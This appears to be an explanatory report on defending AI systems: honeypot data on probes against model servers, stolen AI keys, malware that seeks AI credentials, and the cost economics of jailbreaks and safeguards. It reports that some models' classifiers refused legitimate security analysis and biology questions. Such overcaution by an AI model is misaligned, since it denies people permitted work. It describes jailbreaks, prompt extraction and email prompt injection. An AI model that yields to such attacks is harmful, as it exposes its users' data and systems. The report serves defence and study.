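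The record can also overstate some attacks, because many of the counts that security companies publish include failed attempts. Researchers publish attacks for their novelty, which makes difficult methods look more common than they are. A stolen AI key, by contrast, may be recorded as ordinary credential theft and never appear in a list of AI incidents.

The record is therefore good evidence that criminals steal keys and tamper with packages, but it does little to show that nobody poisons training data. Controlled experiments are a better guide to the danger of attacks that are hard to detect, because the researchers know exactly what they planted and can check whether anyone finds it.

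## What does it mean when someone probes for access to your AI?

An outsider who asks a company's AI server for a list of its models is usually scanning the whole internet and has no particular interest in the company. If the same request comes with a valid key that has never been used for it before, there is a fair chance that someone stole the key. To interpret a probe, a defender has to know how often innocent people do the same thing. The best evidence on outsiders comes from decoy servers, called honeypots.

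### Four questions about every server

Before using or attacking an AI server, a stranger wants to know whether it is running, which model it has, what that model can do, and whether it will answer without payment or permission. Zenity Labs, the research group at the security company Zenity, found that probers typically check the first three in that order.

Probers send a greeting or ask for the software version to find out whether the server is running. To identify the model, they read the list that many model servers show to anyone who asks, or they ask the model itself. Because the owner can list a model under any name, some probers ask for the underlying model and tell it not to repeat the alias, as *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes. They then test what the model can do. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) recorded 144 requests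 that tested whether the model could remember a word, and also recorded attempts to make it read and write files.

If a request with no key or a made-up one gets a real answer, the sender also learns that they can use the model without a valid key. One visitor to Zenity's decoys sent about 23,000 requests saying "hello" to 31 models while trying 40 different keys, including the software's default.

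Simple, harmless prompts suit this purpose. A script can check the reply when a question has only one right answer. A short reply costs the owner almost nothing, so the bill won't reveal the probing. A safety filter is unlikely to block a question about the number of US states, so a missing answer suggests a problem with access rather than a refusal. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, thinks probers kept their questions harmless to avoid setting off alarms. In its records, "hi" appeared 32,716 times and the question about states 27,778 times. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in other honeypot logs and concluded that the senders wanted open models "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

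Trivial questions can also expose decoys. The most common type in Lenhard's logs was a riddle about runaway sheep. The numbers changed every time, so a decoy with a stored answer would get it wrong.

### What the decoys recorded

GreyNoise's decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on your own computer. Zenity's imitated Ollama, the LiteLLM gateway and two programs for running AI applications and agents. Lenhard's employer, Vectoral, sells fraud detection to AI providers. Its 14 decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and vLLM, another program for running models. Two university teams have published more detailed accounts. Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama decoys, and *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes one server that imitated 14 services.

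| Study | Period | Traffic | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | No total given |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was running, 31,000 catalogue requests | Over 1,400 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 |
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |
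| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 |

The rise in the totals is weak evidence of rapid growth because the studies used different numbers of decoys for different lengths of time, and GreyNoise counted sessions rather than requests. Elzer's decoys averaged about 870 requests a day each, and Vectoral's about 1,090. Differences in where the decoys were and what they imitated could easily explain that gap. Even among Elzer's four, the busiest recorded almost eight times as many requests as the quietest.

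A few senders account for much of the traffic. Two addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions, or 88 percent, in eleven days. One visitor to Zenity's decoys greeted eight models exactly 2,619 times each, and another sent 23,000 hellos. Zenity probably included both in its count of 60,000 checks, in which case two addresses made almost three-quarters of them. A large number of probes may therefore mean only that someone left a script running.

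### Researchers or professionals?

GreyNoise divided most of its traffic into two campaigns and judged them differently. In the first, visitors tried to make the decoys connect to an outside server, which would prove that a weakness existed. The visitors came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99 percent of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, which points to shared software. GreyNoise thought the visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they received the connections through a service that researchers commonly use. But it said the scale, and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, suggested that some of them were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

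The second campaign produced the 80,469 sessions. Starting on December 28, 2025, two IP addresses sent requests for more than 70 models from all the major developers, apparently to find badly configured gateways that would give free access to paid models. GreyNoise attributed this to a professional attacker. The two addresses had a long history of attacks on more than 200 known software flaws and had contacted GreyNoise's sensors over 4 million times.

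Neither judgment is certain. Criminals can also use the researchers' callback services, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who did so before installing mining software. An address with a bad history may belong to a rented server that someone else now uses, although that is less likely when both addresses in a campaign have a bad history. The evidence for the professional seems somewhat stronger, because it is based on what the same addresses did elsewhere rather than on a tool that anyone can use.

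Zenity considered the activity it saw malicious because of its volume, the lack of any verified innocent purpose, and the reputation of the senders. Security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But volume is weak evidence of intent, and reputation checks can flag harmless senders or miss malicious ones. Zenity Labs separately described three operators who tried to use its decoys for hacking or related work. The services it checked had flagged none of their addresses.

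### How many probers go on to use a model?

Vectoral's breakdown shows how much of the traffic stops at looking around:

| What visitors did | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Took inventory (model lists, versions, health checks) | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looked for passwords, keys and settings files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacked other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Used a model, including tests | 5.8% | 630 |
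| Tried jailbreaks or prompt extraction | 1.8% | 32 |
| Looked for tool servers | 1.4% | 2,161 |
| Tampered with models or administration | 0.7% | 342 |

(Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests for tool servers, while the table gives it as the number of addresses. Since 1.4 percent of all requests is about 6,000, the table is probably right.)

At most 6.4 percent of the 9,853 addresses that took inventory went on to use a model, since only 630 addresses used one at all. For jailbreaks and prompt extraction, the maximum is 0.3 percent. Much of the use was only testing. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times, about a quarter of all the requests in the "used a model" row.

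Elzer and colleagues found a much higher share, with 1,013 of their 2,793 addresses (36 percent) sending text-generation requests. Their decoys imitated only Ollama, which may have attracted more visitors who wanted a model and fewer who were looking for passwords, but nobody has tested that explanation. Most use was again trivial. About three-quarters of the prompts sent through the main text-generation route were sums, greetings, or requests to repeat or reverse text. Only 19 prompts in the whole study were requests for something harmful, such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

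These percentages apply to decoys, and a real server might fare worse, because a prober who gets a wrong answer to the sheep riddle has a good reason to leave but may stay after finding a capable model. Someone can also probe from one address and return from another, or sell the results to someone else, and the two visits would look unrelated in the logs.

The few who go further can do a lot of harm. One of the three operators in Zenity's account sent a decoy the instructions for an automated hacking agent and aimed the agent at a real auction site. Another listed the installed models, then connected 150 hacking tools. Some of Vectoral's visitors tried to replace the model a server was running. Lenhard points out that an attacker who controls a model's answers could change its tool calls to compromise the computers of developers who rely on it.

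### Target lists or background scanning?

GreyNoise concluded from the second campaign it observed that "They're building target lists." Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, makes a good case that such probes are background scanning. Over 14 days, a small, ordinary web server received roughly 200 requests for models, tool servers and AI assistants' settings files, though it ran no AI and so could not have been chosen for it. The requests for tool servers came from 49 addresses, more than any other kind of probe in the logs.

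Innocent organisations send similar requests. The scans behind SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* mapped Ollama servers around the world, and Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable tool servers on one day in April 2026. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's study, many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, and 71 percent of all addresses sent only one request.

But scanning the whole internet is also the obvious way to build a target list, so both descriptions can be true of the same probe. Operation Bizarre Bazaar, for example, found servers for its marketplace this way. The elaborate checks to confirm which model is answering make more sense if the prober plans to use or sell access than if they only want to count servers.

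A list made this way includes every server that answered, so being on it doesn't mean that anyone has singled out the company. Being listed matters mainly because attackers can go straight to the server if a flaw in its software becomes public. Some attackers may not need to probe, since public search engines for internet-connected devices already list exposed servers. Elzer and colleagues suggest this as one reason fewer than half of the visitors to their server requested its front page.

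Background scanning can also escalate into attacks. When GreyNoise set up decoy tool servers, scanners found every one within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to tool servers. GreyNoise argued that the result was a useful baseline for detecting changes. By August 2026, Wiz was reporting that attackers had exploited flaws in LiteLLM's tool-server features, so defenders can no longer assume that no attack will follow such probes.

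### The same request from inside

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a visitor is dangerous (*D*) after they list the models (*L*):

P(*D* | *L*) = P(*L* | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(*L*)

For outsiders, Vectoral's data show that a request for inventory is at most weak evidence of danger. Such requests came from about 87 percent of its visitors' addresses, so P(*L*) is 0.87. P(*L* | *D*) can be no higher than 1, its value if every dangerous visitor takes inventory. Taking inventory can therefore raise the probability of danger by a factor of at most 1/0.87, or 1.15. If 1 percent of all visitors are dangerous, at most 1.15 percent of those who take inventory are.

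Now suppose that the gateway of the company with the email assistant uses one key, always for the same two models. The remaining figures are invented. In any given week there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief has the key. A thief would list the available models 60 percent of the time. An employee might do so with this key, perhaps to fix a problem, in one week out of 500. If somebody lists the models, the probability that a thief has the key is:

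0.001 × 0.6 / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.002) ≈ 0.23

The probability has risen from 0.1 to 23 percent. If the request also came from an unfamiliar network, and if that is 20 times as likely with a thief as with an employee, the probability rises to about 86 percent. The real figure would be lower if employees tend to fix such problems while travelling, because then the two clues would often occur together for an innocent reason.

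Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same reasoning to show why false alarms matter so much. A network might produce a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 will produce about ten false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2 percent are real, and the person on duty will soon ignore the alarms. An alarm for every outsider who lists the models would have the same problem, since Vectoral's decoys had 700 to 1,000 different visitors a day.

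A ready-made alert, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, applies this idea to Amazon's model service. It fires when someone uses a long-term key to list the models and then run one within 15 minutes. This combination is unusual because most real applications on the service use short-lived credentials. The main innocent cause is an engineer trying out models with a personal key. The alert requires both steps to succeed, so it would miss a thief who runs a model without first listing them, or whose attempts all fail.

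### The first minutes after a leak

In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes how the security company Entro deliberately leaked working Amazon keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The fastest stranger tried a key after 9 minutes, and the average was 17 minutes. Most attempts came from scripts, but some appeared to come from people using a web browser.

The strangers gathered information before they tried to run anything. One checked how much the account was spending, probably to judge what the key was worth. Another checked nine times which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, and all failed because Entro had restricted the keys.

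Other thieves moved much faster. CyberDesserts (2026), in *Compromised in 90 seconds*, left decoy keys on a server that appeared to run AI software. In six cases, somebody used a key about 30 to 105 seconds after it was taken, and in a seventh, after 37 minutes. The security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, saw a thief try stolen decoy keys on Amazon's cheapest text model within ten seconds. These times are consistent with Entro's, which start when the key appears online rather than when the thief reads it, and so include the time it takes somebody to find the key.

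Thieves check for more than access to AI models. A second operator in hrbrmstr's logs made 34 requests in one second about limits on sending email and text messages. One of the thieves in CyberDesserts' test spent six minutes checking the account's identity, storage, email and text messaging in turn. Sysdig found that others check whether the account records prompts.

These checks are useful warning signs because few applications make them. The email assistant needs to read mail and run a model, but it has no reason to check what the account spends or whether anyone is recording its prompts. Accounting and monitoring software may check these things, though normally with its own keys. No single check is a reliable sign of an attack. The thieves in the other two studies used the standard request for confirming whose key it is, but Entro never saw it, perhaps because attackers know that defenders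 watch for it.

Even a good alarm may come too late to prevent the first use of a stolen key. According to CyberDesserts, Amazon's activity log typically takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver a record. Replacing keys every night could still leave a thief with a working key for most of a day. Giving keys few permissions and making them expire quickly helps more, because it limits what a thief can gain in the first few minutes.

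A decoy key gives a clearer signal because nobody has an honest reason to use it. By Bayes' rule, a single attempt is therefore nearly conclusive evidence of misuse. The keys in hrbrmstr's test belonged to an account role that denied every meaningful request, so the thieves' attempts only set off an alert.

### Malware that looks for AI tools

When a program on a company's own machine starts searching for AI tools, the attacker has usually moved past probing from outside. Hammouchi and Lenzini captured one such program in 601 requests from three addresses. If their decoy had run it, the program would have searched the machine's memory and files for passwords and keys, prioritizing those for the LiteLLM gateway. It would then have tried to use the machine's cloud identity to collect more.

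The program was designed to return what it stole inside an ordinary-looking reply from a tool server. A company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft. A second version appeared three days after the first and could search more cloud systems, so somebody was still improving it.

Wiz saw attackers do similar things on its decoys. Some read the gateway's master key from memory, where a disk search wouldn't find it. They also asked the model to name itself, which would help them decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on. Here, you can tell that the trivial question is part of a serious attack because the person asking it is already inside the system.

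Malware on employees' computers can steal logins as well as keys. Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines and found 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired when the data was released in August 2026. Changing the password may not cancel a stolen token, so the company also has to end every open session.

Legitimate software, such as backup programs and security scanners, sometimes reads the same files. But the company can list the programs it has approved for this and investigate any others, which it can't do with every visitor from the internet.

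### Why silence doesn't show safety

An attacker with a stolen key can go directly to the AI provider and never contact the company's servers, so a defender who sees no probes can't conclude that nobody is interested. Some of the people who used CyberDesserts' decoy keys had never visited the server the keys came from. One group was still trying a key at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts had taken the server down.

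A lack of attacks on decoys is no more reassuring. Decoys mostly record untargeted traffic, since an attacker who wants one company's price list has no reason to visit a university's fake server. Skilled visitors may also recognise a decoy and leave. Hammouchi and Lenzini admit that theirs couldn't reason and answered faster than a real model would. Nobody used the keys they planted, but they say this is because they hadn't put the keys where thieves would find them.

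Defenders also can't count attackers by counting addresses. About 65 percent of the addresses in Elzer's study contacted only one of the four decoys. They could have belonged to hundreds of people with narrow interests or to a few who spread their scans over many addresses. Blocking an address may stop one script for a while, but the defender learns little about who is behind it.

### Matching the response to the signal

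A company can respond to most outside probes without finding out who sent them. If a server accepts requests from strangers, the company has to fix it whether the probe came from a student or a criminal.

| Signal | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders ask for models on a server that refuses them | Routine scanning | Keep the server updated, and don't chase each address |
| Outsiders get a list of models | The server is exposed | Take it off the public internet or require a login |
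| Outsiders get answers from a model | Somebody may be using it | Close access, then check the bill and any connected tools |
| Outsiders download a file containing keys | Theft | Remove the file and revoke every key in it |
| A valid key makes unusual checks of models, spending, quotas or logging | Possible theft | Disable or replace the key, then investigate |
| Somebody uses a decoy key | Almost certain theft | Find out how they got it, and replace any real keys stored nearby |
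| An unapproved program searches a machine for AI keys | Somebody has broken in | Isolate the machine, revoke its keys and end its users' sessions |

The third row requires some judgment because the company may have made the model public on purpose. In that case, a greeting from a stranger is normal use, and the company should look for signs of abuse, such as one client trying dozens of keys.

The name a visitor gives is poor evidence of who they are. The thief in hrbrmstr's logs used the names of well-known AI companies' web crawlers, hoping that defenders would let the requests through. Those companies publish ways to check whether a crawler is genuine, usually from its network address, but even a genuine crawler has no legitimate reason to download a file of passwords.

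Replacing a key quickly matters more than being certain it was stolen. At a 23 percent chance of theft, the company's suspicion will usually be wrong, but replacing a key may take only a few minutes, and a thief can run up a bill of tens of thousands of dollars with a stolen one. If replacing the key would interrupt a service that customers depend on, the company can prepare a second key in advance and switch to it. It also has to find out how the first key leaked. If that key was in a file that anyone can download and the company puts the new one there, the next scanner will find it too.

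## When does raising an attacker's costs protect a system?

Making an attack harder protects a system if the attack then takes more money, time or effort than the attacker will spend, and no easier route leads to the same harm. Either condition can suddenly stop holding, for example if somebody publishes a jailbreak that took an expert a day to find, or if a rival developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

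### The case for cost as a goal

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so none of those systems could stop every attack. Their defences can still protect them, because attackers have limited time and money, and many will give up or do something else if an attack takes too much of either.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a calculation. A hypothetical developer is worried about novices who want an AI assistant's help with large-scale harm. Novices are defined as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer estimates how long these novices would keep working on a plan before giving up, and how much time the safeguards would add.

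The second estimate comes from hired testers, who try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests while the developer records how many they obtain and how long it takes. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds to their total the time a separate team needed to get a new one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan requires 100 answers and a novice can use five a day. The plan takes 20 days with an unguarded model, or 80 if getting around the safeguards adds another 60. Suppose also that half of the people who start would persist for 20 days, but only one in 20 would persist for 80. The safeguards then stop nine out of ten of those who would otherwise have finished, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer.

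The argument is weakest in its estimate of how long attackers will keep trying. A criminal has a reason to stop when an attack costs more than it earns, but somebody who wants to kill people has no such break-even point. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because the safeguards then have few chances to slow an attacker.

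### One attack, many users

The main objection to relying on cost is that attackers can share an attack, which spreads its development cost *F* over more uses. When the number of uses *n* is large, raising *F* adds little to the cost per use, *F*/*n* + *c*.

The UK institute needed seven expert-hours to jailbreak a well-defended model. At an assumed $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,400 to develop. If only the finder uses it, that person bears the whole $1,400. If a thousand people use it, the development cost is $1.40 each. But if the model's developer blocks the jailbreak after ten uses, the cost is $140 each. To reach the same $140 with a thousand users, the developer would have to make the jailbreak take 700 hours to find instead of seven.

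These are averages, and few users would pay exactly that share. If the finder posts the jailbreak for free, everyone else pays only the marginal cost *c*. The fix doesn't raise costs for the first ten users, but the eleventh has to find a new jailbreak or wait for someone else to find one.

Some dangerous groups already share knowledge of how to jailbreak AI systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and The Cognitive Revolution says the training passes between cells. The Decoder quotes the researcher Antonia Juelich as saying that the group's use of AI remains conventional, though some former members told her the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

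### How fast can the defender respond?

Detection and repair matter as much as initial difficulty because they limit *n*, the number of users who share the cost of an attack. If a published jailbreak gains 50 users a day (an invented rate) and is fixed after one day, the $1,400 cost is spread over 50 users, or $28 each. If the fix takes 30 days, 1,500 users share the cost and it falls to about 93 cents each.

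In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its models every 24 hours using jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, that appear online, or that researchers report for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If risk still rises, the developer has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices with the jailbreak still had to carry out their plans. A month would be far too slow against attacks that take days or minutes. The company with the email assistant, for example, could lose its price list minutes after a malicious email arrives.

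Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real repair. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the US government's order of June 12. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Those 18 days aren't a typical repair time, because the model was offline and the company was under unusual pressure.

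A developer also can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

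OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but their reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether the finder may tell the other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that involve hacking is more open and lets finders tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix its models. Without such figures, outsiders can measure how hard a jailbreak is to find but have to guess how long it will keep working.

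### What delay is worth

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if people make use of the delay it causes. The UK AI Security Institute argues this using the idea of an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. In that time, governments can prepare and defenders can use the new capability themselves.

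Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the buffer doesn't last because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising. A terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model good enough for that task. Keeping such models away from everyone would therefore require controlling more and more people and ever smaller computers. Toner would rather delay their spread for a while and use the time to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security.

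Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying access to a capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by spotting the capability earlier. Toner warns that it may still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

For hacking, the lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models looks short, because some hospitals, according to The Cognitive Revolution, take more than a year to install security fixes. A seven-month delay helps a software company that can fix its product in a week, but it won't help those hospitals unless they install fixes faster.

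The buffer also depends on how well other models are defended. If four developers have equally capable models and only three guard a dangerous skill well, the buffer for that skill ends the day the fourth releases its model. The institute acknowledges that it is very difficult to ensure that every model with a given capability is well defended, and that this gets harder as the capability becomes cheaper to develop.

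### Moving to the weakest model

FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model", because an attacker who gets a refusal from one model will probably try others. The attacker may give up, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model that complies.

FAR.AI therefore proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered example of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets it to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Like FAR.AI's tests, the standard covers only fixed attacks, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. A model that fails can be broken in ways that other developers already know how to prevent.

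To help developers meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend layered classifiers like those leading developers already use, monitoring the model's reasoning, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. They also recommend testing combinations of jailbreaks, because these often work better than single jailbreaks. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, but the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year to develop.

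A shared minimum would also make models easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet its standard.

The usual reply to the claim about the weakest model is that attackers lose capability by switching models. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and removing their refusals can make them worse. The Combating Terrorism Center says that doing this to the largest models has uncertain results and degrades performance in many cases. An attacker whose plan needs the best model available may therefore gain little from an easier one.

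How much an attacker loses by switching models depends on the task. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would have lost nothing by switching for that task. The two models that FAR.AI broke for under $300 were their developers' flagships, so "weakest" refers to their safeguards, not their abilities.

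An attacker's cost depends on the cheapest model to compromise that can do the task. FAR.AI put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. Raising Fable's cost to $140,000 would still leave the attacker's cost at $58 for a task both models can do, but it could make a great difference for a task only Fable can do. Developers therefore get the most from strong safeguards on whatever their model can do that others can't.

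The Minimal Standard also would not remove the attacker's easiest option if only closed models met it. Gleave expects misuse to move to open-weight models in that case, and The Cognitive Revolution reports that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

### What defences cost the defender

The most visible drawback is that defenses also block legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a "safety margin". An attacker whose jailbreak gets a request slightly past the classifier is likely to reach only something harmless inside the margin. A wider margin gives more protection against small failures but blocks more honest users.

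Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic also blocks penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems, because the classifiers can't tell whether the owner has given permission. Such caution can hinder defenders. The Cognitive Revolution reports that when OpenAI investigated its models' break-in at Hugging Face, it had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help with the analysis.

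Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions. When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system passed the question to a weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that retraining the classifier reduced these handovers by about 85 percent. But the system still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

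Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less feedback, but it can reduce users' trust in the developer. Anthropic apologised for hiding the safeguards that applied when people used Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, according to Fortune (2026). The company agreed to make the safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined them.

Identity checks let a provider block less by giving verified professionals more access. They also make bans more effective, since a banned user can't easily open another account. But they burden honest customers, exclude people without the right documents, and may not work quickly enough. In June, the government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

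Gleave suggests a minimum deposit instead. In the earlier example of an attacker who loses ten accounts for each success, raising the price of an account from $10 to $100 would raise the expected cost from $115 to about $1,100. Honest customers who were going to spend the $100 anyway would pay no more, though a student might not have it. The deposit would barely affect criminals who pay with stolen cards.

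Monitoring reduces privacy. The company with the email assistant could record every prompt, which would help it trace an injected instruction or a stolen key. But the log would also contain employees' mail and passages from the company's price list, so an attacker who got into it could read them without using the assistant. Deleting the log sooner would reduce that danger, but it might also destroy the evidence before anybody notices an attack.

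### Choosing what to spend on

A defender with a limited budget can start with the harm that matters most, list the ways an attacker could cause it, and raise the cost of the cheapest one. The defender then compares them again, because a different one may now be cheapest.

Suppose the company most wants to keep its price list from a rival, who would pay up to $2,000 for it. The table shows invented estimates of what each route would cost the rival. The company's first change is to require an employee's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. The second is to give employees physical login keys, which make a stolen password much less useful.

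| Route to the price list | At the start | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email | $20 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tricking an employee out of a password | $400 | $400 | $6,000 |
| Bribing a contractor who can read the list | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| **Cheapest route** | **$20** | **$400** | **$3,000** |

The first change makes the email attack 250 times as expensive, but the rival's cheapest route costs only 20 times as much as before, because stealing a password is now cheaper than the email attack. Spending more on email defences wouldn't raise the rival's cost any further. After the second change, every route costs more than the list is worth to the rival. A model that resists jailbreaks better wouldn't have helped, since the rival doesn't need a forbidden answer.

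The company should also count what each change costs. If 100 employees each approve five messages a day and spend ten seconds on each, together they spend about 83 minutes a day on approvals. At $40 an hour over 250 working days, that is about $14,000 a year. Moving the price list to a folder that the assistant can't open might cost almost nothing, and would stop the email attack from reaching the list through the assistant. But employees would lose the assistant's help with quotations, which could be worth more or less than $14,000 a year.

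A different harm needs its own list. If the company is more worried about a thief running up a bill with its gateway's keys, requiring approval for outgoing mail won't help. A spending cap would limit the loss, though it wouldn't make the theft harder.

Estimates like these are guesses, and they differ between attackers. A disgruntled contractor who can already read the price list doesn't need to bribe anyone, so their cheapest route costs nothing. The estimates also go out of date. If the company later lets its assistant browse the web, the price list could leak through a web address without any approval, and the rival's cost might fall back to $20.
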